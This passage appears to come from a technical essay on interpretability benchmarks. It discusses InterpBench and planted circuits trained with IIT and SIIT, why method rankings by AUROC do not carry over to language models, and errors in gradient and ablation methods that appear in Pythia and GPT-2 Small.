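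Critics agree that this is worth doing, but they point out that a model trained realistically may not learn the algorithm we expected, while forcing it to learn a particular algorithm may make the algorithm or the training unrealistic. The comparison of IIT and SIIT may be a small example, since the model with the less reliable circuit looked slightly more natural. The critics don't consider the problem unsolvable, but they warn against treating a higher score on InterpBench as progress in itself, as one might with a benchmark of a model's abilities.

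The evidence so far supports the critics on this point, because method rankings change too much between settings for us to choose the best method for a language model by its AUROC on planted circuits. Planted circuits have been more useful for explaining errors, and those explanations can be tested in language models. At least two errors that can be derived in a toy model also occur in real ones. Kramár and colleagues found in Pythia models that gradient methods miss important queries and keys when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. Gong and colleagues found that single ablations in GPT-2 Small identify the backup heads only slightly better than chance.
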